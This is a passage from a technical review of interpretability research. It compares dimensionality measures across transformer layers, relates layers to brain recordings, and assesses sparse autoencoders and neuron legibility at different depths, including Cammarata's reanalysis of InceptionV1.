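The team trained small networks to read properties of a passage from each layer. Passage length became harder to read as the peak in dimensionality began. Within the peak, the networks nearly reached their best accuracy at detecting two swapped words, a word that made no sense in context, or two clauses in the wrong order, and they mostly kept that accuracy in later layers. This abstract information was therefore still available after the dimensionality had fallen. Individual words became harder to identify during the rise but easier again after the peak, probably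 because the model was preparing to output a word.

Multiple-choice questions are closer to the decisions that animals make in experiments. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) tested 28 open models on them. They also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate layers, to see when the right answer became readable. Across layers, the intrinsic dimension of the neurons' output clearly rose and then fell, while that of the residual stream changed more gradually. In most models, the peak came around or slightly before the depth where the answer became readable. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that intrinsic dimension falls as a model settles on an answer. Similarly, in the monkeys that Viswanathan and colleagues studied, the prefrontal code became low-dimensional after the animals had compared the numbers.

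### Matching layers to brain areas

Researchers usually compare a layer with the brain by fitting a weighted sum of the layer's activity to each point of a brain scan, then testing its predictions on new data. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) did this for three sizes of OPT and one of Pythia, using scans of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, and the correlation between intrinsic dimension and prediction performance ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 depending on the model.

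In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 of 24 predicted brain scans best. From that layer on, those predictions got worse, while a decoder trained to read the next token improved sharply. Cheng and Antonello concluded that a model first composes an abstract representation and then extracts a prediction from it. The change was more gradual in Pythia. A layer with more varied activity may also predict brain scans better because it gives the fit more information to use, so good predictions do not prove that the model and the brain represent language similarly.

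Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, found a similar relationship for vision. They used brain scans of eight people looking at photographs, and predicted the brain activity from language models' representations of the photographs' captions. The best predictions came from two text embedders, which are models tuned to represent the meaning of a whole text. In both, the layers just after the last high-dimensional phase best predicted activity in visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The team also tested whether photographs with similar patterns in the brain had similar patterns in the models. On that test, areas for faces and bodies again matched layers soon after the high-dimensional phase, but areas for places matched layers close to the end.

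It is less clear whether depth in a network corresponds to position in the cortical hierarchy:

- *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) reports that early sensory areas matched the lower layers of a model that processes video and sound, while language areas, including one in the frontal lobe, matched the deepest layers.
- *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared the order of a model's layers with the timing of brain responses to words. The two corresponded more closely in larger models and when models received more context.
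- *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found almost the same pattern across the cortex at all 12 layers of mBERT, a small older model, in three languages.

These comparisons mostly concern understanding stories, videos and pictures. The evidence for premise (1) comes largely from animals choosing actions, so a match with a frontal language area is weak evidence that a layer resembles the prefrontal cortex during a decision.

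*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) describes a vision network built to reproduce people's rapid choices. It reports that dimensionality, measured by the participation ratio, increased sharply in the network's last two convolutional layers, where individual neurons became less informative about the direction people had to report. In the final layer, dimensionality fell and individual neurons became more informative again, so the direction was hardest to read from single neurons just before that layer.

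Some recordings near the brain's motor areas also suggest simple codes. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex* proposes that neurons with varied responses all encode one decision variable, so the population's activity moves along a curve. However, low dimensionality may partly result from how the experiments were designed. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* points out that in earlier studies of a parietal decision area, animals used a single movement to report both their choice and when they had finished deciding. Having animals report these with separate movements might reveal another dimension.

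### How the answer reaches the output

Mark Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (August 2026) describes in detail how small transformers move from abstract content to a prediction. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models, each with 125 million parameters, that differed only in their random seed, and analyzed the five that were usable.

Attention and neurons both add vectors to the residual stream. Oskin used the unembedding to convert each vector into token scores, then measured the angle between those scores and the model's final scores. An angle of 0° means the vector favors exactly the tokens the model ends up favoring, and 90° means it has no overall tendency to favor them. The angle for attention vectors was 75–96° in every layer. For neuron vectors, it stayed near 85° through most of the network, then fell to about 55° over the last four layers.

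Oskin argues that this arrangement protects the prediction. Attention averages vectors from different tokens, and if those vectors already contained next-token predictions, the average would blur the predictions together. To test this, Oskin took the vectors that attention averages and rotated them 10° toward the directions that the unembedding reads. This increased the prediction error 64 times as much as rotating them 10° in random directions, and at 20° the ratio was 84.

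In a matched control, Oskin applied the same rotations without averaging vectors across tokens. The ratios dropped to 1.05 and 1.14, so the extra damage came from mixing tokens. The comparison works only for small rotations, because large ones damage the model whatever their direction. It also does not directly explain why the neurons' vectors point away from the final scores in most layers, since neurons do not mix tokens. Oskin suggests that attention determines the position of a workspace that the neurons share.

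With the logit lens, the model's final choice became the top token at layer 9.2 on average and stayed there in later layers. For 39% of tokens, this happened only at the last layer.

A model could produce this prediction by rotating its abstract content into a form the unembedding can decode, or by adding new content. Oskin found the rotation that best turned the stream at layer 8 into the stream at layer 11. It accounted for only 38% of the change, and about 64% of the resulting state was new content. The stream's norm also grew by a factor of 1.74, which no rotation can cause. As a check, Oskin inserted an artificial rotation into a network, and the method recovered it perfectly. Neurons in the last few layers supplied nearly all of the answer's score, with about a third of it coming from the final layer.

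A late layer can therefore contain both abstract content and a growing prediction, added together. This suits sparse dictionaries, which assume that features add. But in Oskin's models, the directions of abstract concepts rotated together by about 29° from one layer to the next. Between models trained from different seeds, the directions were about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated directions, even after Oskin aligned the unembeddings. So a dictionary learned from one layer may fit later layers poorly, and its directions cannot simply be copied to another model.

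### Why two measures of dimensionality disagree

Oskin measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, which was about ten in the middle of the network and at least 70 at the last layer. This appears to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found a peak in the middle. The small size of Oskin's models does not explain the difference, because *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension also rises and then falls in GPT-2 small, which is about the same size.

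Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the data vary in within a small neighborhood, so it does not depend on how the whole set curves. The participation ratio measures how evenly the total variance is spread over straight directions. It can be much higher than the intrinsic dimension when the data curve, or much lower when a few directions have most of the variance.

As an example of curvature, suppose many neurons respond to an angle, each with a bell-shaped response centered on a different angle. As the angle changes, the population's activity traces a closed loop, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. If the standard deviation of each bell is a sixtieth of the full circle, the loop curves through so many directions that its participation ratio is about 23.

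For the opposite case, suppose activity varies independently in 12 directions, and one of them has 100 times the variance of each of the others. The intrinsic dimension is 12, but the participation ratio is

$$\frac{(100 + 11)^2}{100^2 + 11} \approx 1.2$$

Both occur in real networks. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) measured the text embedder BGE-large, *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured six language models, and *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) measured a speech recognizer.

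| Representation | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 158 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2 small, last layer | 1.4 | 12.7 |
| Speech recognizer, layer 15 | 57 | 9.0 |
| Speech recognizer, layer 17 (last) | 37 | 12.3 |

The participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension can move in opposite directions without contradiction. In the speech recognizer, the participation ratio fell toward the output while the intrinsic dimension rose. Language models showed the reverse pattern.

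Oskin's rising participation ratio may not be typical of transformers, either. GPT-2 small has nearly the same design as Oskin's models, but two directions contain 90% of the variance in its last layer. In Qwen models, the same concentration occurs in the middle layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links it to a few coordinates with extremely large values, which some models, such as Llama 3 8B, lack. In Pythia, Cheng and Antonello found that a layer's participation ratio had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well the layer predicted brain activity, while its intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.90.

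Estimates of intrinsic dimension can conflict as well. Quemy estimated 10.9 at a middle layer of GPT-2 small and 12.7 at the last one, while *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports a late fall for the same model. Quemy measured only a few layers, so he could have missed a peak between them.

### Dimensions that affect the output

Neither measure shows how many dimensions a network uses. Quemy tested this by keeping only some of the last layer's dimensions and applying the unembedding to the result. The six models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, needed about 70–90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity, a measure of prediction error, within 5% of its normal value. GPT-2 small needed 640 of its 768 dimensions.

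Pushing GPT-2's last layer along its eight highest-variance directions changed the output only about a fifth as much as equal pushes in random directions. Removing the variation along the top two while keeping their average barely hurt the model's performance. A dictionary trained to reproduce variance could therefore use much of its capacity on directions that barely affect the output.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on what one wants to read from the representation. Six coordinates from a middle layer of GPT-2 small were enough for a fairly good estimate of the uncertainty of its next-token prediction. When Quemy compressed the last layer to eight coordinates, the prediction stayed the same for 34% of tokens, but 39% needed more than 128 coordinates. Rare tokens needed the most. Much of the high dimensionality near the output thus comes from the need to distinguish a large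 vocabulary.

Oskin's experiments give another reason not to equate dimensionality with ability. Training every layer to point toward the final prediction reduced the average participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality, from about 25 to 14 in the early and middle layers. Inserting a fixed rotation halfway through the network, together with training that separated the two phases, raised it to 54. Models of both kinds that trained successfully scored close to normal on the language tests. Oskin notes that larger models or harder tasks might reveal a drop in performance.

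These numbers are also hard to compare with those from brains. Posani and colleagues computed participation ratios from 16 conditions, which limited every region's score to at most 15, whereas researchers usually measure language models on thousands of unrelated passages. Neither measure tests for nonlinear mixing, because ten independent variables of equal variance that are simply added together can produce a dimensionality of ten on both.

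### Two parts of the late layers

In the last third of its layers, a language model represents abstract content and then shifts to producing the next token. Where this shift happens varies between models. It begins around layer 17 of 24 in OPT-1.3B, and the answer typically becomes readable around layer 9 of 12 in Oskin's models, so in these models much of the last third is already involved in producing the next token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, Anthropic's researchers saw the shift to upcoming tokens only in the last few layers. They used a different method, so the comparison does not show that the shift happens later in larger models.

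Each part of premise (2) needs its own test. For layers that hold abstract content, the comparison with the prefrontal cortex is plausible but incomplete. Intrinsic dimension has often peaked before these layers, and only tests that vary named variables can show how strongly the layers mix those variables. In Zeng and Wang's test, late layers combined context with other variables but still encoded context in a largely abstract format.

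Motor areas are a better comparison for the layers that produce the next token, and Tye and colleagues list them among the places where specialized neurons are most common. Representations in these layers need many dimensions, but the unembedding gives every token a direction, so each of these directions is already labeled by its token. High dimensionality is therefore weak evidence that these layers are illegible.

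Most of these measurements come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, many of them several years old. The account of how the answer reaches the output is based on five models with 125 million parameters each, and the largest model in Quemy's tests of middle layers had 0.6 billion. It remains uncertain how far the same division holds in the most capable current models.

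## How well sparse dictionaries work at different depths

If premise (4) is right and sparse dictionaries miss the abstract, goal-relevant computation in late layers, they should do worse there than in earlier layers. Researchers can test this with the SAEs that several groups have trained at every layer of a language model. They have to assess separately how accurately an SAE reconstructs a layer's activity, how well its latents can be described, and how those latents affect the model's output.

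Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that explain more of the variance in a layer's activations don't always preserve the model's predictions better. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that learn a dictionary only for the part of the activations that a linear map can't predict from an earlier layer. They explained less variance than ordinary SAEs, but the model's predictions suffered less when their reconstructions replaced the original activations.

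### What reconstruction errors cost a model

The simplest reconstruction score is the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Because variance is a poor guide to what affects the output, researchers also run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations and measure how much the loss increases. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

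Many papers convert the added loss into a percentage "recovered", using the loss added by setting the layer's activity to zero as the baseline. If zeroing adds 10 to the loss and the SAE adds 0.12, the SAE recovers 98.8%. The percentage is this high only because zeroing a layer's activity makes the model useless.

Lost training compute is a more informative unit. A model's loss falls slowly as its training compute $C$ grows, roughly as $L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of training removes. Let $R$ be the model's loss above that floor and $\delta$ the loss that the SAE adds. The model with the SAE inserted then performs like one trained with this fraction of the compute:

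$$\left(\frac{R}{R+\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, chosen for illustration, an added loss of 0.12 reduces a model's performance to that of one trained with about a tenth of the compute. A dictionary of 16 million latents caused a drop of about that size in the GPT-4 test that Sharkey and colleagues cite. An added loss of 0.03 would still be equivalent to losing almost half the compute.

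Converting added loss into lost compute requires knowing how a model's loss depends on compute, and papers that compare layers usually report the added loss itself. Within one model, both measures rank the layers the same way, because more added loss always means more lost compute. The percentage of loss recovered can rank them differently, because it is measured against zeroing the activations, which raises the loss more at some layers than at others.

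### Reconstruction from layer to layer

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released the first large open collection of SAEs, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They found that performance varied smoothly and was consistent throughout both models, with no general collapse toward the output.

At any given layer, SAEs on the residual stream increased the model's loss more than SAEs on the output of attention or the neurons, although all three left similar shares of the variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because every later layer reads the residual stream, so even a small error there can increase the loss a lot.

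*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a less favorable result for the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using prompts for specific tasks. With about 100 latents active per token, the unexplained variance ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22, and it was no higher in the three layers after that. Prompts for a narrow task share much of their content, however, and if researchers measure variance around the prompts' own average, reproducing that shared content does not count as explained variance.

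Other models show different patterns:

- In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs on the residual stream preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much worse around layers 2–4, and gradually better from layer 5 to the end. The explained variance was substantial throughout.
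- In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that reconstruction error tended to fall with depth.
- In Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, explained variance peaked at 85% in layers 3–4 and fell to 77% at layer 17. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) interprets this as a sign that later representations are more distributed and harder to compress.

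The evidence from language models therefore shows no steady decline in how well sparse dictionaries work as depth increases. He et al. suggest that stronger mixing of features may explain the drop around layers 2–4 in Qwen. If so, mixing causes the most trouble near the input, the opposite of what the neuroscience argument predicts.

Where reconstruction gets worse, illegible features are only one possible reason. Researchers usually give every layer the same number of latents and allow about the same number to be active at once, so a layer that represents more features at once will be reconstructed less accurately, even if each feature is easy to name. Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error in a middle layer was close to zero at the start of a text and rose over the next tokens, which is consistent with more features becoming active as context builds up.

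Some weaknesses are limits of a particular dictionary and come from its training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs, for example, did worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament, probably because they were trained mostly on English text.

### The error that larger dictionaries leave

If an SAE's error consisted only of features it had not yet learned, a large enough dictionary would remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activity $x$, and split the error into two parts:

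$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The linear part made up between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A missing feature can produce this kind of error. If an SAE has no latent for a direction, its error contains the activity along that direction, which a linear map can recover from $x$.

Nonlinear error can come from the encoder's on/off decisions. Suppose a latent switches on only when the activity along its direction exceeds 0.5. While the latent is off, the error equals the activity, so it is 0 at an activity of 0 and 0.3 at an activity of 0.3. At an activity of 1 the latent is on and the error is 0 again, so the error is not a linear function of the activity.

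Engels and colleagues' nonlinear error does not measure how strongly a layer mixes task variables, so it is distinct from nonlinear mixed selectivity. In the mouse code $(s, c, 0.5 \cdot sc)$, a dictionary that represents only $s$ and $c$ leaves the error $(0, 0, 0.5 \cdot sc)$. The missing feature is a nonlinear combination of the task variables, but the error is entirely linear because it is just the third neuron's activity. A larger dictionary could remove this error by adding latents for "match" and "mismatch".

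At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, larger SAEs had less linear error than smaller ones but about the same nonlinear error. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. If the trend continues, adding latents will never eliminate the error at that sparsity.

This floor was clearest in the middle of the network. As dictionaries grew, nonlinear error fell somewhat at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, both almost three-quarters of the way through, and also at two early layers. Only a few SAEs were available for these layers, so the difference is uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that an irreducible error appears mainly in late layers.

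Another result does set the last few layers apart. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the squared length of the error from the activity. Suppose the error is a sum of missing features with nearly perpendicular directions, and each feature $j$ has a strength $z_j$ that is either 0 or $a_j$. The squared length is then about

$$\sum_j z_j^2 = \sum_j a_j z_j$$

The two sums are equal because $z_j^2 = a_j z_j$ whether $z_j$ is 0 or $a_j$. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of feature strengths, so a linear map can predict it well. Through most of the network, such a map explained roughly 80–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. It did much worse in the first few layers, and its accuracy dropped steeply in the last few. The error just before the output may therefore have a different structure, but this test does not show that it is larger or harder to describe.

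The nonlinear part also affects the model's performance, since adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. Engels and colleagues then trained a separate SAE on each part. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features, but they are too small to show that it contains none.

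It is still unclear what nonlinear error consists of. *Gemma Scope* listed finding "truly non-linear features" as an open problem. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) still listed it a year later, when it released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Describing latents from both sides

Most descriptions of latents cover only the texts that activate them. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) also describes how latents affect the model's predictions. It examines 250 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of five layers.

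A language model wrote a description of what activates each latent, another of the tokens it promotes, and an account of how the two are connected. Liu and colleagues scored each in a different way:

- For the input score, a language model used the description to write prompts that should activate the latent and similar prompts that should not. The score combines the success rates on both kinds of prompt.
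- For the output score, the researchers amplified the latent in texts where it was already active and recorded which tokens became more or less likely. A description gained points for covering promoted tokens and lost points for covering suppressed ones.
- For the connection score, a language model judged from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the proposed link.

The table gives the scores of the first drafts. Its last column is the output score of an earlier, simpler method on 100 of the same latents.

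| Layer (of 0–25) | Input score | Output score | Connection score | Output score, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 3.7 | 0.46 |

Descriptions of what activates a latent got worse after layer 0 and then changed little. Descriptions of what a latent promotes, and of how this connects to what activates it, were best at layer 24, the second-to-last layer.

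An AI agent then revised the descriptions for up to ten rounds. The share of latents that passed all the tests rose from 8% to 80%, and was highest in layer 24, at 90%. The agent used the test scores to decide what to change, so the revised results partly reflect optimization for the tests. The first drafts are therefore better for comparing layers. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that many descriptions are poor because the system writing them did too little work.

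Late latents are easier to describe by what they promote because their effects are more direct. Let $d$ be the latent's direction and $u_t$ the direction that the unembedding uses to score token $t$. Amplifying the latent by an amount $a$ in the last layer changes that token's score by about

$$a\,(u_t \cdot d)$$

apart from a rescaling step before the unembedding. In an earlier layer, attention and neurons in all the layers that follow also react to the change, so the tokens it promotes are harder to predict from its direction.

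A late latent can activate on very different texts. One that promotes "8" might be active after "5 + 3 =", after "the atomic number of oxygen is" and after a question about how many legs a spider has. Because these texts share few words, someone who saw only the texts might miss the pattern, but the promoted token makes it obvious.

The pattern in Gemma did not hold in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where Liu and colleagues also tested 100 latents, using SAEs from *Qwen-Scope* (2026). After revision, the last layer scored highest on both input (0.85) and output (0.57), and layer 7 scored lowest on both (0.66 and 0.18). These figures are rough because each layer had only 20 latents, but they are further evidence against a steady decline with depth.

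Among the 215 Gemma latents with good descriptions of both what they responded to and what they promoted, 64% responded to one concept and promoted a different but related one. One latent at layer 24, for example, responded to text about eligibility for a program and promoted "apply" and "file". Another 29% responded to and promoted the same concept, and the remaining 7% showed no clear connection. A label that describes only what a latent responds to, or only what it promotes, would often be incomplete. Two researchers from the team rated 40 of the latents without seeing the automatic scores, and their ratings matched the scores on whether the connection was good enough in at least 92% of cases.

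One latent at layer 18 responded to a combination of tokens. The team tried almost the entire vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, one at a time, and none activated it. When they put "Despite" first, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". Neuroscientists find similar combinations near decisions, but a person can still describe this one in a few words as something good after "Despite".

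These scores cover only what a dictionary has captured, so an SAE could have well-described latents at layer 24 and still leave the hardest part of the computation in its reconstruction error. For the part that dictionaries do capture, the evidence on descriptions does not support premise (4).

There is also evidence that single latents can affect a model's decisions. He et al. looked for a latent that would make Qwen3 models refuse requests, and found one at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B. Amplifying it raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts in one test set from 60% to 76%, and for safe prompts from 4% to 10%. In Qwen3-4B, amplifying a similar latent raised the rate from 69% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. Amplifying a random latent in Qwen3-4B instead almost eliminated refusals of unsafe prompts, so changes this strong can disrupt a model in several ways. The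 experiment shows that the chosen latents influence refusal, but not that they account for the models' normal refusals.

### Controls with random networks

A high interpretability score is meaningful only if a network that has learned nothing scores lower. Heap and colleagues tested whether one does by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They then gave the model texts with marked tokens and had it use each description to judge which marks showed where the latent was active.

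In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. A further control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scored near chance, so the test could detect an absence of structure.

A random network can produce describable latents because it preserves much of the information in its input. If every "cat" token starts as the same vector, random layers turn those copies into vectors that still have something in common, so an SAE can learn a latent for "cat". The latent's description is accurate, but it is about the text, and the network has computed nothing interesting.

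To tell such latents apart from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy increased with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models, whose latents did not become more complex in later layers.

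Scores are hard to compare between layers because early latents may score highly for tracking single tokens, which are easy to describe. Liu and colleagues noticed that latents at layer 0 often captured word fragments, capitalization or punctuation. The drop in the input score from 0.93 to about 0.8 may therefore reflect features becoming more abstract rather than illegible.

Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, whose directions barely moved from their random starting points, also scored almost as high as fully trained ones. These two controls apply at any depth, and they weaken the evidence against premise (4), since the high scores in late layers might partly have the same causes. This problem affects the output scores less, because they depend on what happens when researchers change a trained model's activity.

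### Dictionaries with a hierarchy or interactions

A standard SAE selects its active latents in a single pass and gives all latents equal status. Some newer designs change one of these properties. Matching pursuit works in steps instead. It picks the direction that best matches the activity, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activity is (1, 0). The dot products are 1 and 0.8, so an encoder that relied on them alone might activate both latents. Matching pursuit selects the first direction, subtracts its contribution, and stops because nothing remains. This stepwise subtraction suits features that form a hierarchy. Once it removes the part of the activity that "spider" and "ant" share, the two are easier to tell apart.

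Engels and colleagues applied a related method, gradient pursuit, to existing Gemma Scope dictionaries. The total unexplained variance decreased by 3–5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed, so a weak encoder is unlikely to be the main cause of that error. But the test kept the dictionaries fixed, and one trained together with the stronger encoder might do better. In 2025, Valérie Costa, Thomas Fel and colleagues built such an SAE and found that it could represent hierarchical features that standard SAEs handled poorly.

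*Gemma Scope 2* uses another form of hierarchy, called Matryoshka training. The first group of latents must roughly reconstruct the activity on its own, a larger group that includes the first must reconstruct it more accurately, and so on. This is meant to keep general features from splitting into many specific ones. McDougall and colleagues say it is still an open question whether it solves that problem.

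A more direct response to nonlinear mixing is to let latents interact. A dictionary with interactions between pairs reconstructs activity as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j\,d_j + \sum_{j<k} z_j z_k\,e_{jk}$$

where $e_{jk}$ is a direction that contributes only when latents $j$ and $k$ are both active. For the mouse code, if we allow negative values for simplicity, two latents equal to $s$ and $c$ and one interaction direction (0, 0, 0.5) are enough for a perfect reconstruction. The interaction recovers the 11% of the variance that the latents for $s$ and $c$ miss.

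A plain SAE can also represent interactions between features, but it needs more active latents than the interaction model. If ten features are active and every pair interacts, a plain SAE needs 55 active latents, 10 for the features and 45 for the pairs, while the interaction model needs only the 10 for the features. With the interaction model, a person could learn ten names and a set of rules for combining them.

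A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs, so a practical model has to restrict which pairs it uses or compress them. The model also cannot represent a combination of three or more features unless it adds terms for those.

Omar Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* (2025) added a small nonlinear component to an SAE to capture interactions between features, and reported a large reduction in reconstruction error. This suggests that plain SAEs of the same kind miss structure that a nonlinear model can use. It does not establish that the network combines features in the same way, because almost any flexible added component will reduce the error. A stronger test would compare the nonlinear model with a plain SAE of equal size, check whether people can name the interactions, and measure whether changing them has the predicted effect. It would also need to cover several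 depths, since premise (4) is specifically about late layers.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope published negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations when tested on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. SAEs trained on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to do less basic research on SAEs but to keep using them as one tool among several.

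*Gemma Scope 2* reflects this change. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE architectures and more interested in tracing computations through large models and debugging strange behavior. They also added dictionaries that span several layers, partly because a model can spread a feature over several layers, and separate SAEs would then each find only part of it.

Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers already know. To detect harmful intent, for example, researchers can collect labeled examples and train a linear decoder on them. An SAE is at a disadvantage on such tasks because it has to divide its latents among everything in its training text. Peng and colleagues argue that the strength of SAEs is in discovering concepts nobody has thought to label. The DeepMind team's experience partly supports this, since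 they found SAEs fairly useful for noticing problems in their datasets.

Liu and colleagues' work suggests a partial remedy for another known weakness of latents, which is how well they steer a model toward a concept. Researchers often choose a latent by what activates it, but steering depends on what the latent promotes in the model's output. When the team used both criteria to choose among latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 23% higher than without any selection.

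The classifier results are the best evidence here for a weak form of premise (4). Harmful intent is directly relevant to what a model should do next, and the SAE latents lost some of the information about it. But a linear decoder could still read that information from the original activations, so the loss came from the dictionary. The result also isn't evidence of a problem specific to late layers, because dictionaries leave out part of what a network represents at every depth, and the amount does not reliably increase toward the output.

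## Whether late-layer neurons are legible without a dictionary

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because they could describe almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied most closely. They could describe many neurons near its input, such as curve detectors. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report, puts the usual estimate for the last layer at 5%. A neuron in another deep layer became the standard example of polysemanticity because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The explanation seemed to be superposition, meaning that the network had more features than neurons and so represented unrelated features in the same neuron.

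In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread this evidence, some of which he helped find in 2019. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are legible without a dictionary, and that InceptionV1's late layers looked illegible because of the model's design and the tools people used to study it.

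### Retraining the image classifier

Cammarata trained a network of about the same size as InceptionV1 on the same images, but with newer architectural features. In the new network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, so each layer adds to a running total as in a transformer. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, which may matter because each of its layers has to pass along everything that later layers need, as well as compute something new.

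Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons had caused the illegible neurons in InceptionV1, one would expect the small versions to have them too.

However, a classifier's last hidden layer is a favorable place to look for legible neurons. It comes just before the scores for 1,000 categories that people chose and named, so training pushes its neurons to represent things people can name. It is more like the layers of a language model that predict the next token than the layers that represent abstract content.

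Some of the confusion came from how researchers used to study neurons. An algorithm adjusted an image until it activated a neuron as strongly as possible. The training set has many pictures of cats and dogs, and according to Leiphone, the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata kept the artificial images closer to the way real photographs activate a neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it. This showed that the cat-and-car neuron responds to sharp V shapes, including fox faces and jets of water, and that round shapes suppress it. The neuron therefore has a single function when described in terms of shape, just as the neuron that responds to written and spoken praise has a single function when described in terms of praise.

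Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network to see what a real shortage of neurons does. The ten neurons detected broad features rather than arbitrary mixtures. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because the layer is early and curves are common in photographs, whereas the toy models of Elhage and colleagues represented only rare features in superposition.

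### How neurons grow

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron repeatedly starts detecting, during training, cases adjacent to those it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final neuron looks polysemantic, but each step in its development makes sense.

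A short chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a chain that someone constructs afterwards is weak evidence. Leiphone illustrates such a chain with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Watching a neuron acquire its cases in that order is better evidence. Cammarata did this while retraining the original InceptionV1, using the least legible neurons he could find, and reports that they spread to reasonable neighboring cases.

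A neuron can have a sensible history without being legible. Someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". A description of the neuron has to list its main branches, so a neuron with many branches would need a long description.

### Counting jobs in a language model

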